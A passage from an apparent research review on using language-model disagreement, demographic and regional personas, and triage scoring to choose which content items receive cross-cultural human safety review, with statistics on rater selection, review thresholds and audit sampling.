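
| Score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and justifications combined | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Differences between justifications only | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of the five verdicts | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| One version's consistency over ten answers | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Trained classifier | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Flagging everything | 0.50 | 0.40 |

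With about 250 contested comments, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the size of the lead over the simpler scores is uncertain. The trained classifier is also a weak baseline, because it learned from only 200 comments and its inputs were statistics about the five versions' answers, not the comments themselves. The combined score still relies on some human labels, since Wawer and Chudziak used another 200 rated comments to choose its similarity threshold.

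Sending every split to reviewers would save little work. On 762 of the 1,000 comments, fewer than four of the five yes-or-no verdicts agreed, which means they split three to two. Five coin tosses would split that way only 62.5% of the time. The roles themselves probably explain the excess. In the one example that Wawer and Chudziak discuss, the versions concerned with harm and community norms voted to remove the comment, while those concerned with free expression and the law voted to keep it. Whenever these four versions vote like that, the result is a three-to-two split regardless of the fifth verdict.

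People who reviewed all 762 comments would find at most 250 contested ones, or one in three, compared with one in four in a random selection. The F1 of 0.59 therefore requires a rule that flags fewer than 600 comments. For example, a rule that flagged 400 comments, 192 of them contested, would give this score, and reviewers would find contested comments at nearly twice the rate of random review.

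The benefit depended on the differences between the roles. When all five versions had the same instructions, F1 fell to 0.50, slightly below the score from differences between justifications alone. F1 fell to 0.53 without the role concerned with harm and to 0.54 without the one concerned with free expression. Changing the model had less effect. F1 was 0.57 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.58 with MiniMax M3.

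A project using this method must therefore decide which viewpoints to write into the instructions, and it may miss content that divides people in other ways. None of the five roles represented a culture. The target was also variation among all raters, so the study measured only general disagreement.

### Splits that come from unclear rules

Different models can also disagree without being assigned roles. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes or contains moral rhetoric. For each task, 13 models labelled 100 texts using a codebook of written instructions. The models ranged from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers labelled the same texts using the same codebooks, without discussing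 them.

The team measured the models' disagreement with Gini impurity, which is twice the variance of their votes and so runs from 0 to 0.5.

| Tasks | Average Gini when the three people agreed | Average Gini when they split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided people. Even so, an 11-to-2 vote produces a Gini of about 0.25, so most of the models often agreed on texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 American crowd workers to label a selection of the texts. These workers disagreed more on the texts that had divided the models, so the pattern wasn't limited to the three researchers.

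For one task, the team rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people, measured by a chance-corrected score similar to kappa, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, though two of the smaller ones did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

If better instructions make a disagreement disappear, the cause was probably the old instructions rather than a difference in values. Disagreement among models can therefore be useful for finding rules that need rewriting, but that is different from finding cultural divides. The three people in this study were all Harvard doctoral students working from one codebook, so their disagreements provide little evidence about how cultures differ.

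Unclear rules and cultural divides can also affect model disagreement in opposite ways. An ambiguous comment makes raters of every background hesitate, and models may be uncertain about it too. But two groups can both find a comment clear and still judge it in opposite ways. The D3 comment about the Catholic Church, for instance, divided two quadrants completely. If every model labels such a comment safe, as one of the groups does, the models will agree and the comment won't reach a reviewer.

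In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fit a simple model to each rater's past labels to try to distinguish misunderstandings, ambiguous policies and differences in values. The model uses 483 concepts, such as ammunition, that a text might mention. Comparing the fitted models shows which concepts lead one rater to say "unsafe" and another to say "safe". The method works for human and language-model raters, but learning what matters to a cultural group this way still requires labels from its members.

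Models may also disagree because their developers trained them to different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models scoring the safety of other models' answers disagreed substantially with one another, even though each was reasonably consistent with itself. It attributes the disagreement to the lack of a shared definition of safety. A project could therefore mistake a difference between two companies' policies for a difference between two cultures.

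### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

A more direct approach is to tell the model whose opinion to give. A project could ask the model for each group's likely rating and compare the answers, as the trained models in the previous section do, or ask it which of two groups would object more.

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested the second question with GPT-4 on DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 112 people each rated for safety. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median rater. The researchers then asked it whether white raters or those of another race (Black, Asian or Latinx) had found each conversation more unsafe. Its answers had almost no correlation with the actual differences.

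Small groups account for some of this failure. Each racial group averaged about 22 raters, so the measured gap between two groups has a standard error of up to 0.15, and even a perfect predictor would have correlated only modestly with it. GPT-4 is also an old model. Another early study, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), found that naming an ethnicity in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 predict Black participants' offensiveness ratings but made no difference for GPT-4.

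Among the larger studies that followed, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled. Without a demographic profile, the models best matched the ratings of White and college-educated people. The researchers then told each model to answer as a person with a certain gender, age, race or education, or a pair of these, and checked whether its predicted spread of ratings moved closer to that group's real one.

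For instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as assistants, the average effect was close to zero, but the effects on different groups went in opposite directions, most clearly for offensiveness. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the models' match with Black raters fell by 0.074 when they were asked to answer as Black raters, and their match with Asian raters and with women fell by 0.035. The next table, which gives average offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, shows why.

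| Group | Actual difference from the average rater | Change in the model's rating when told to answer as this group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models correctly predicted the direction of the gap between Black and White raters but overestimated its size by about half. They also predicted a gap between women and men that didn't exist. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile brings out a stereotype of what the group finds offensive.

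Such a persona can still produce splits that look useful. Suppose that a model calls a comment unsafe if its offensiveness score is above 0.5, and that answering as a Black rater adds 0.08 to every score. The persona and the default answer will then differ only on comments that originally scored between 0.42 and 0.5. People often disagree about borderline comments, so reviewing these would find more contested items than reviewing a random selection. But the split would not show what Black raters in particular object to.

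By contrast, base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, moved closer to every group on average when given a profile, though they started out much less accurate. Larger models matched human ratings better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, prompted five small open models with every combination of the available rater attributes on five tasks. Predictions were best with one to three attributes, and complete profiles made them worse. Profiles helped most on toxicity, where including a rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised Mistral's kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. Three of the five models did best with no profile on offensiveness, and four did on politeness.

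Even the successes are probably overstated. The toxicity data has eight attributes, which can be combined in 255 ways, and the best of 255 results will usually beat the baseline partly by chance. A project without ratings from each group couldn't tell which combination to use.

None of these persona experiments compared safety judgments across countries or cultures. Saakyan and colleagues did, and the models they prompted to answer for each cultural quadrant could not reliably do better on D3 than always answering "unsafe".

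### Giving the model regional knowledge

The most encouraging result comes from *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026), which gave a language model information about each region as well as its name. The benchmark contains 10,709 prompts for image generators that describe everyday scenes. Each scene includes something documented as offensive in one region, such as an insulting gesture or a political code. Another 2,648 prompts describe harm that anyone would recognize. The model scored every prompt from 0 to 10 seven times. For six of the scores, it took the role of an anthropologist from a particular region and received a summary of that region's history, religion and social norms. For the seventh, it had no cultural role.

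On the culture-specific prompts, the persona from the relevant region gave an average score of 7.74, compared with 6.92 from the version without a role. On the general prompts, the two differed by only 0.02. Each persona also scored its own region's prompts 0.58 to 1.35 points higher on average than the other five personas did.

The knowledge in the summary seems to matter more than the persona. When Jang and colleagues gave the East Asian persona the summary for Europe, its average score on East Asian prompts fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 it reached with no summary. A uniform increase in strictness can't explain this pattern. In a simpler test, adding a persona raised the scores GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave to the East Asian prompts by 0.58 and 0.82 points. It also raised their scores on the general prompts by 0.25 and 0.18, so part of the increase was extra strictness.

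This experiment tests recognition of known symbols more than judgement of contested opinions. Native speakers confirmed that every culture-specific prompt was harmful in its own region, and the general prompts are harmful everywhere. The experiment therefore can't show how often a persona would find offence in a scene that people from its region consider innocent. A triage model with many such false alarms would waste reviewers' time. The experiment's codes and gestures also don't cover disputes like the one over the Catholic Church comment, where everyone understands the words.

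### Errors that models share

Every version of this approach treats agreement among models as a sign that an item needs no cross-cultural review. That is reasonable only if the models don't make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent nine models from seven developers were. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human answers each. An error here means a departure from the majority of those people. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

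$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and on about 29 of these most people gave a different one. A project that reviewed only the items on which the models disagreed would miss all 29. The rank correlation between the spread of the models' answers and the spread of people's answers was 0.30. Noise in the human data can't explain much of this weak correlation, because 100 answers per item measure the spread well.

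Using models from different developers helped only a little. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different ones. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli did not try assigning roles to the models.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt, which together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so another prompt added less independent information than another family did.

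Giving a single model different roles can leave most of its errors in place. In a preliminary experiment for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 825 utterances twice, each time with a persona modelled on one of two human experts. The two versions disagreed on 110 utterances. Each matched the experts' agreed label only about 41% of the time, so both must have given the same wrong label on at least 380 utterances, all of which would have been missed by reviewing only the disagreements.

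Similar limits appear on content closer to safety. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, took 1,000 comments, each with at least 50 human ratings, and had 32 models label them as toxic or not. They used the share of models that called a comment toxic to estimate the share of people who did. The estimate was about as accurate as one from 1.5 randomly chosen people, so having two people rate each comment would give a better estimate than using all 32 models.

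Choosing models for their differences somewhat improves a panel's estimates of human opinion. Li and colleagues began with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with models whose errors were less alike. The new panel's estimates were better in all eight cases they tried. But they needed human ratings to know which models to swap, so a project using this method would still have to collect them.

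Models may also share errors about a particular demographic group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model's labels preserve what a pool of raters has in common. On DICES-350, Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed when the pool included all raters. When the test compared them with each of 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma passed for every group. The other three all failed for Latinx raters. If models differ from a group in the same way, they can agree with one another on the items where that group dissents.

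In Movva and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rated as safe 27 conversations that more than half of the raters found unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given mild advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. Other models with the same tolerance for such advice would also rate these conversations as safe, so disagreement among the models would not reveal the raters' objection.

### Which tests compared cultures

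The studies used very different groups and models:

| Study | Groups compared | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wawer and Chudziak | None | GPT-5.4-Nano, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, MiniMax M3 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | None | 13, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Kohli | None | Nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Li and colleagues | None | 32 |
| Movva and colleagues | Racial groups in the United States | GPT-4 |
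| Occhipinti and colleagues | Gender, age, race and education | 23 open models, up to 70 billion parameters |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Demographic groups, with country only in a task about emotions | Five open models, up to 12 billion parameters |
| *AltRA-Test* | 13 demographic groups | Includes GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Jang and colleagues | Six world regions, played by personas | Includes GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
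| Saakyan and colleagues | Four cultural quadrants | Includes Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano |

Only the last two compared cultures in a safety task, and only Saakyan and colleagues checked the models against ratings of the same items by people from different cultures. Neither study tested whether disagreement among models predicts which items divide those people. None of the ten used the strongest models of late 2026, which may better predict how particular groups react.

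The human ratings in D3 could be used to test whether disagreement among models reflects cultural divides and not only borderline comments. Researchers could have current models label its 4,554 comments in five regional roles, which would take about 23,000 short answers. It would be evidence of cultural divides if the models split more often on comments that divide the quadrants than on comments that are equally disputed within every quadrant.

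## How should the predictions direct human review?

Saakyan and colleagues recommend using a triage model's scores to set priorities when money is short. They do not specify which rule to use for selecting items, how many raters each item needs, which groups those raters should come from, or what to do with the answers.

### Which items to review first

The simplest rule is to start with the highest score and work down until the budget runs out. A project could instead review everything above a fixed threshold, or multiply each score by the harm that a wrong label would do. Here are three invented items, with harm on a scale from 1 to 10:

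| Item | Score | Harm of a wrong label | Score × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a saint | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Remark about a politician's accent | 0.55 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Folk remedy for a child's fever | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 |

If the remark arrived before the joke, the three rules give three different orders:

| Rule | Order of review |
|---|---|
| Highest score first | Joke, remark, remedy |
| Threshold of 0.5, in order of arrival | Remark, joke (nobody reviews the remedy) |
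| Score × harm | Remedy, remark, joke |

Reviewing items in order from the highest score keeps the workload fixed, which suits a dataset that is already complete. A threshold suits a continuous stream because the project can decide whether to review each item as it arrives, but the workload then varies with the content.

The right threshold depends on costs. If review costs $c$ and leaving a wrong label in place costs $L$, reviewing an item with probability $p$ of being wrongly labelled is worthwhile when

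$$pL > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Twelve ratings at DIVE's rate of 45 cents cost $5.40. If a wrong label would cost $18, review is worth paying for when the predicted chance that an item is contested is above 30%. If a wrong label would cost $180, that threshold falls to 3%. Multiplying each item's score by the harm from a wrong label applies the same logic to individual items. This calculation somewhat overstates the value of review, because it assumes that every contested item is wrongly labelled and that review always corrects the label.

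Thresholds and harm weights also work only if the scores are realistic probabilities. Saakyan and colleagues trained their classifiers on a set in which half the comments were culturally sensitive, so the scores would be too high for a queue in which only 10.9% of comments are sensitive. The standard correction multiplies the odds by 0.109/0.891, or about 0.12. The three scores then fall from 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30 to 0.33, 0.13 and 0.05. Their order stays the same, but no item now passes the 0.5 threshold. Under the harm-weighted rule, the joke (0.33) moves ahead of the remark (0.26), while the remedy (0.50) stays first.

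The harm weights are judgments too. People from different cultures may disagree about whether blasphemy or folk medicine is more harmful, so a single team shouldn't set the weights alone. None of these rules produces a representative sample, so estimating error rates for the whole dataset also requires random audits or weighting the sample, the subject of *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

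### How many raters to ask

A project could buy the same number of ratings for every chosen item, but many items need only a few. Under sequential rating, it starts with a few raters per group and buys more only where they could change the verdict. Saakyan and colleagues didn't design their cultural sensitivity score for this, but it can guide the process:

1. Get three ratings from each group.
2. For each group, calculate $H$ (the probability that most of its members find the item unsafe) and $S$ (the probability that this is true of that group and of no other).
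3. For each group, work out whether one more vote from it could move any group's $S$ across 0.5.
4. Buy the next rating from the group where this is most likely, and stop when no single vote could do it.

Suppose all three raters in group A call an item unsafe and one of three in group B does. Group A's $S$ is 0.64, so the item counts as culturally sensitive. The next vote would have these effects:

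| Next vote | New $S$ for group A | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| A rater from A says unsafe | 0.67 | No |
| A rater from A says safe | 0.56 | No |
| A rater from B says unsafe | 0.47 | Yes |
| A rater from B says safe | 0.76 | No |

Another rater from A can't change the verdict, so the project should ask someone from B. Under the model behind $H$, the chance that this person will say "unsafe" is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ is the number of unsafe votes out of $n$. Here that chance is 40%.

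Most harmless items would need only the first six ratings. If 10% of people in both groups would call an item unsafe, the process stops there 95% of the time. D3 has about 30 ratings per comment, so this could greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. If half of each group would call the item unsafe, the process stops after six ratings only 53% of the time. Extra raters can't settle a true 50–50 split, so a project needs a maximum number of ratings per item and a way to record unresolved items.

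Looking only one vote ahead can also end the process too soon. If 60% of group A object to an item, there is a 29% chance that only one of the first three raters from that group will object. In that case, if no rater from group B objects, group A's $S$ is 0.29, and one more objection from A would raise it only to 0.47. The process would then stop and treat the item as uncontested, even though two more objections would raise $S$ above 0.5. Starting with five raters per group, or looking two votes ahead, would reduce this problem but require more ratings.

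### Which group the next rater should come from

The gap between two groups' opinions is only as certain as the opinion of the group with fewer raters. If shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the groups call an item unsafe, and the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ raters, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

Take an item with 27 ratings from group A and three from group B, where both shares are really 50%.

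| Extra raters | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.304 |
| Ten from A | 0.300 |
| Unlimited from A | 0.289 |
| One from B | 0.268 |

One more rater from B reduces the uncertainty more than any number of extra raters from A.

The difference is even larger when a group has no raters. If three of 15 raters in group A call an item unsafe, $H$ for that group is 0.01, and another vote could raise it to 0.02 at most. For a group with no raters, $H$ starts at 0.5 and the first vote moves it to 0.25 or 0.75, although one rater can't represent a whole culture.

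A project may also want to ask the groups whose objections others most often miss. In DIVE, 85 of the 123 culturally sensitive items were found unsafe only by Quadrant III (traditional, survival), as were 107 of the 130 in DICES-990 and most of those in D3. CREHate had no raters from Quadrant III, and 92 of its 174 culturally sensitive items were found unsafe only by Quadrant II (secular, survival). These counts also depend on how many raters each quadrant had.

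Another approach is to spend more of the rating budget on groups whose ratings a language model predicts poorly. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a language model to predict people's ratings and a second model to predict the size of its errors from raters' demographics. The method then collects more human ratings from groups with large predicted errors, updating the predictions after each batch, and weights the human ratings to correct for the unequal sampling. This produces an estimate of each group's average rating with a confidence interval, but it doesn't identify which individual items divide the groups.

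### Experiments in choosing items and raters

Researchers have studied active learning, or how to choose which items people should label, for more than 30 years. The goal is usually to train an accurate classifier with as few labels as possible. The classifier learns from the labels collected so far, people label the items it is least sure about, and the cycle repeats. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that active learning normally assumes each item has one correct label and a person who always provides it. On subjective items, the classifier may be unsure because people disagree, and the usual rule would keep choosing those items even when the classifier has nothing more to learn about them.

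Goh and Mueller's *ActiveLab* (2023) estimates at each step whether to get another label for an already labeled item or a first label for a new one. It treats conflicting labels as mistakes, so it could discard a minority's sincere judgment.

In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared ActiveLab with seven other methods. They had nine or ten freelance workers label 3,000 texts from each of three collections, classifying news by topic, consumer complaints by type and films by genre. They then simulated each method using these labels. No method was best on all three. The complaints were the only collection on which ActiveLab did significantly better than choosing items and raters at random. Methods that asked several people about the same text tended to do better than methods that looked for the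 single best rater. The study scored every label as right or wrong, so it provides no evidence about items on which raters sincerely disagree.

In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler and colleagues (2023) first trained a model to predict how much raters would disagree about an item. As Gruber and colleagues describe it, the method then chooses the items where this prediction differs most from the classifier's uncertainty. Another label is more useful when the classifier is confident about an item that will probably divide people. It would add little if the classifier already predicts an even split and people are likely to split evenly.

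*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) built on the earlier design with a separate output layer, or head, for each rater. It combined the heads' predictions for each item and chose the items where the combined prediction was most uncertain. Wang and Plank tested this rule and others on two hate speech datasets. One had 1,120 tweets, all labelled by the same six people. The other had 27,665 posts labelled by a pool of 18 raters, with at least three raters per post.

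Performance levelled off after about 30% of the labels, the basis for the paper's claim of savings of up to 70%. In one example, a model at this point reached 94% of the F1 it would have reached with all the labels. On the tweets, however, choosing items at random was slightly better for predicting where raters would disagree, which a triage model needs to do. Collecting every available rater's label for a few items also worked better than collecting one label each for many. Wang and Plank caution that the model's uncertainty may not match disagreement in a different pool of raters.

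van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, chose the rater as well as the item, and bought one rating at a time. They tested four ways of choosing raters on DICES-990, where dozens of people had rated each conversation. The next table shows how many ratings each one saved compared with using them all. It also shows how often, near the end of the process, an item's collected ratings were about as divided as its full set.

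| Rater chosen | Ratings saved | Items with about the right amount of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37% | 64% |
| The one whose earlier items were least like this one | 36–38% | 62% |
| The one most inclined to give the rarer label | 33% | 57% |
| The one least similar to the other raters | 30% | 17% |

Choosing raters at random saved almost as much as the best method, so most of the saving probably came from buying ratings one at a time. Collecting all available ratings for each chosen conversation saved only 0.1%. Seeking out unusual raters helped early on, but later made many conversations look more divided than they were, which would be a serious problem for a project that uses the ratings to decide what is contested. Choosing raters carefully improved predictions for some of the people the model otherwise represented worst. It made little difference to the budget on two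 other datasets, which had only three or four ratings per item and so few raters to choose from.

All these experiments replayed existing ratings, and none chose raters by culture. The savings were in training a classifier, which is a different task from finding contested items. A safety queue will contain both noise and genuine disagreement, but Gruber and colleagues note that most methods assume either that all disagreement is noise or that all of it is genuine.

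### Workflows that already route items to people

The retailer Wayfair uses language models to check whether photographs meet 11 rules for a product's main image. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that routes each photograph to a language model that answers directly, the same model with time to reason, or a person. The router sends a photograph to a person when both versions of the language model will probably fail or when neither seems reliable enough.

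On 1,405 test photographs, the results were as follows. The figure for random review is a calculation from the published results.

| Method | Sent to people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model for everything | 0% | 69.3% |
| Random photographs to people, the rest to either version | 21.7% | About 76% |
| Photographs with low model confidence to people | 20.0% | 82.0% |
| Wayfair's router | 21.7% | 82.8% |

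Targeted review therefore raised accuracy about seven percentage points more than the same amount of random review would have. The simple rule based on the models' stated confidence did almost as well as the router, whose main advantage was using less computation. All the accuracy figures count every human decision as correct. That is reasonable for a rule about text printed over a photograph, but a single reviewer's answer on a contested safety item may be just one side of the dispute.

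A dataset of financial disclosures shows this problem more clearly. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 4,000 passages from financial statements with five accounting requirements, and had three language models judge whether the passage in each of the 20,000 pairs met the requirement. They kept the models' label for the 11,161 pairs on which all three agreed, and sent the rest to three junior analysts. All three analysts judged a set of 161 pairs, which included many of the hardest cases, and they were unanimous on only 81. Two senior specialists reviewed the splits. For most of the other pairs sent to the analysts, only one analyst gave a label, and a second might have disagreed with many of those labels.

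Review can also improve the labelling instructions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, six language models labelled 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early codebook. Experts then labelled some of the cases on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. Models using the new version matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that experts had revised over six months. When experts answered general questions about the difficult cases instead, the best result was 60.5%.

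The rewritten codebook took only a few extra hours of expert time. Part of its advantage may come from a language model writing instructions for other language models, so people might not find it clearer. But the experiment suggests that reviewers should give reasons as well as labels.

None of these workflows involved safety review by people from different cultures, and no study in this section reports a live trial of such review. Saakyan and colleagues tested their triage models only on items that people had already rated. A trial would need to randomly assign new items to a triaged queue or an ordinary one, give both the same budget, and count how many contested items raters found in each.

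### What to do with the answers

Once raters have confirmed that an item is contested, a project has several options.

A filter must either block an item or let it through, so someone has to make a single ruling on each disputed item. Akasukpe and colleagues used the majority label when their analysts split two to one, and their senior specialists settled the remaining disputes. When a dispute is cultural, however, the choice of adjudicator may decide the result. A Quadrant I panel would probably rule differently from a Quadrant IV panel on the D3 comment about the Catholic Church.

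**A project can store each group's votes** and decide later how to use them. For the comment about the Church, storing only the overall share of 38% unsafe would hide the fact that 0 of 8 raters in Quadrant I and 5 of 5 in Quadrant IV called it unsafe. Gruber and colleagues suggest treating a label as a whole probability distribution. Here the votes could become Beta(1,9) for Quadrant I and Beta(6,1) for Quadrant IV, which also reflect how much evidence there is. A developer could then test a chatbot against each group's judgments separately.

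Saakyan and colleagues warn that collecting more information about raters makes them easier to identify, and that people could use data on cultural differences to stereotype individuals. Even if the full distribution of ratings is stored, someone still has to decide what a filter should do.

A developer could use raters' local judgments to allow a response in one country and block it in another. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, has raters judge each response within the legal and social context of a particular place. In India, for example, it used separate groups of four raters for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English.

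Regional rules follow local standards, but they can also enforce a local majority's prejudice. Only one of five Quadrant II raters found the CREHate post about Uganda and homosexuality harmful. If a platform followed the majority, it would leave the post up in the places where gay people may have the least protection. Location is also a poor guide to a user's values, since migrants and minorities may not share the views of most people around them.

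If reviewers say they were unsure what a rule covered, the project should rewrite the rule and have new raters judge the same items. It should also record whose standard the new rule follows, because even if the raters now agree, the rewrite may have settled a real dispute in one culture's favour.

The raters' reasons can help a project choose among these options. If raters were confused about a term, the project needs a better guideline. If groups understood the item the same way but consistently rated it differently, the difference is worth storing. A single strict ruling is easier to justify when the content could lead to serious injury anywhere.

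### When the strictest group always wins

Labeling an item unsafe whenever most people in any group object to it would prevent a majority from overruling a group that sees a real danger, but it could also make chatbots refuse harmless requests, a risk that Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge. In D3, this rule would mark at least 485 more comments unsafe than a rule requiring objections from two quadrants. Those 485 comments are 10.9% of the comments with valid ratings from at least two quadrants. One of them is the comment criticizing the Catholic Church, so the rule would suppress criticism of a powerful institution even where most people consider it acceptable.

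Chance makes the problem worse, because each additional group adds another small panel that might object. Suppose 30% of people in each of four quadrants would call an item unsafe, so a clear majority in every quadrant finds it safe. The next table shows how often the project would block it anyway.

| Rule for blocking the item | 3 raters per quadrant | 15 raters per quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters in any quadrant object | 62% | 19% |
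| $H$ is above 0.9 in any quadrant | 10% | 0.3% |

Requiring stronger evidence greatly reduces these mistakes, but it also misses more real objections. If 70% of one quadrant would object, a majority of a 15-person panel from that quadrant will say "unsafe" 95% of the time, but $H$ will exceed 0.9 only 52% of the time. A project could require weaker evidence when the possible harm is severe and stronger evidence when the complaint is about taste.

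That requires asking about danger and offence separately. *Pluralis v0.1* does this by having raters judge both safety and cultural appropriateness. For safety, they decide whether a response encourages or enables material harm, illegal acts or physical danger, and grade the severity on a five-point scale. If a response is rated safe but inappropriate, the developer could then change the chatbot's tone or add context instead of making it refuse. The distinction won't settle every case, because the safety judgment includes illegal acts, and some countries outlaw blasphemy or the promotion of homosexuality.

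Choosing which items to review can also skew labels in one direction. Saakyan and colleagues' definition covers items that only one quadrant considers unsafe, so a triage model trained on it flags labels that may be too lenient. Reviewers would then have many chances to change "safe" to "unsafe" but few to change "unsafe" to "safe". To correct excessive caution as well, the project would need to train the model to find items that only one quadrant considers safe, and reserve part of the review capacity for them.

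## What is lost when review concentrates on contested items?

A triage model saves money by leaving most items unreviewed, so many of its mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose a project has 10,000 items, of which 1,090 are contested (the prevalence in D3), and can afford to review 2,000. Each review uses enough raters from every group to settle whether the item is contested. If the project reviewed the model's 2,000 highest-scoring items and a quarter of them were contested, it would find 500 contested items, compared with about 218 in a random selection of the same size. It would miss the other 590, and it couldn't tell whether it had missed 50, 590 or 3,000.

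### Contested items with low scores

A missed item keeps its existing label, which may come from a single group of raters. Missed items also tend to differ from those the project finds, because a model is likely to give low scores to content unlike the contested examples in its training data. In D3, only 12 of the 485 culturally sensitive comments were ones that Quadrant II (secular, survival) alone found unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues split the sensitive comments at random, so about eight of the 12 would have gone into the training set and two into the test set. A model could miss every comment of this kind and lose only two or three percentage points of measured recall.

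Other datasets do little to fill the gap. Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that report both the demographics and the countries of their raters. Quadrants II and IV are underrepresented in these eight.

One remedy is to set aside part of the budget for an audit sample, which consists of items drawn at random for review whatever the triage model says about them. Suppose the project reviews the 1,600 highest-scoring items and a random 400 of the remaining 8,400. If a quarter of the 1,600 are contested, that leaves 690 contested items among the 8,400, or 8.2%. The audit would find about 33 of them. Scaling up from the audit gives an estimate of about 690, with a 95% margin of error of

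$$1.96 \times 8{,}400 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.082 \times 0.918}{400}} \approx 230$$

| Use of 2,000 reviews | Contested items found | Estimated total in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All on the highest scores | 500 | No estimate |
| 1,600 on the highest scores, 400 on an audit | About 433 | 1,090, give or take 230 |
| All at random | About 218 | 1,090, give or take 140 |

(The margins in this section ignore a correction for sampling a large share of a finite dataset, which would make them somewhat smaller.)

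With the audit, reviewers find 67 fewer contested items. The loss will be smaller if precision is higher at the very top of the ranking, because the 400 reviews given up would be the least productive. In return, the project team learns that about one in 12 of the items it would have skipped is contested, and can decide whether that justifies a bigger budget.

An audit of this size is still too small to reliably reveal rare blind spots. If the dataset resembled D3, Quadrant II alone would find only about 27 of the 1,090 contested items unsafe. Even if the model gave all 27 low scores, the audit would have a 28% chance of including none of them. If a project found none in 400 items, it could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75%, or 63 of the 8,400 items. A project worried about a particular culture could audit more content from or about the relevant countries. It would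 also need raters from that culture to review the audit sample, because otherwise nobody would register the objection.

### Rates that describe only the reviewed items

If the project reviews only the top 2,000 items, a quarter of the items it reviews are contested, which is more than twice the true rate of 10.9% for the whole dataset. Using the reviewed items to estimate the dataset's rate would therefore introduce selection bias, because the model picked them for review when they seemed likely to be contested.

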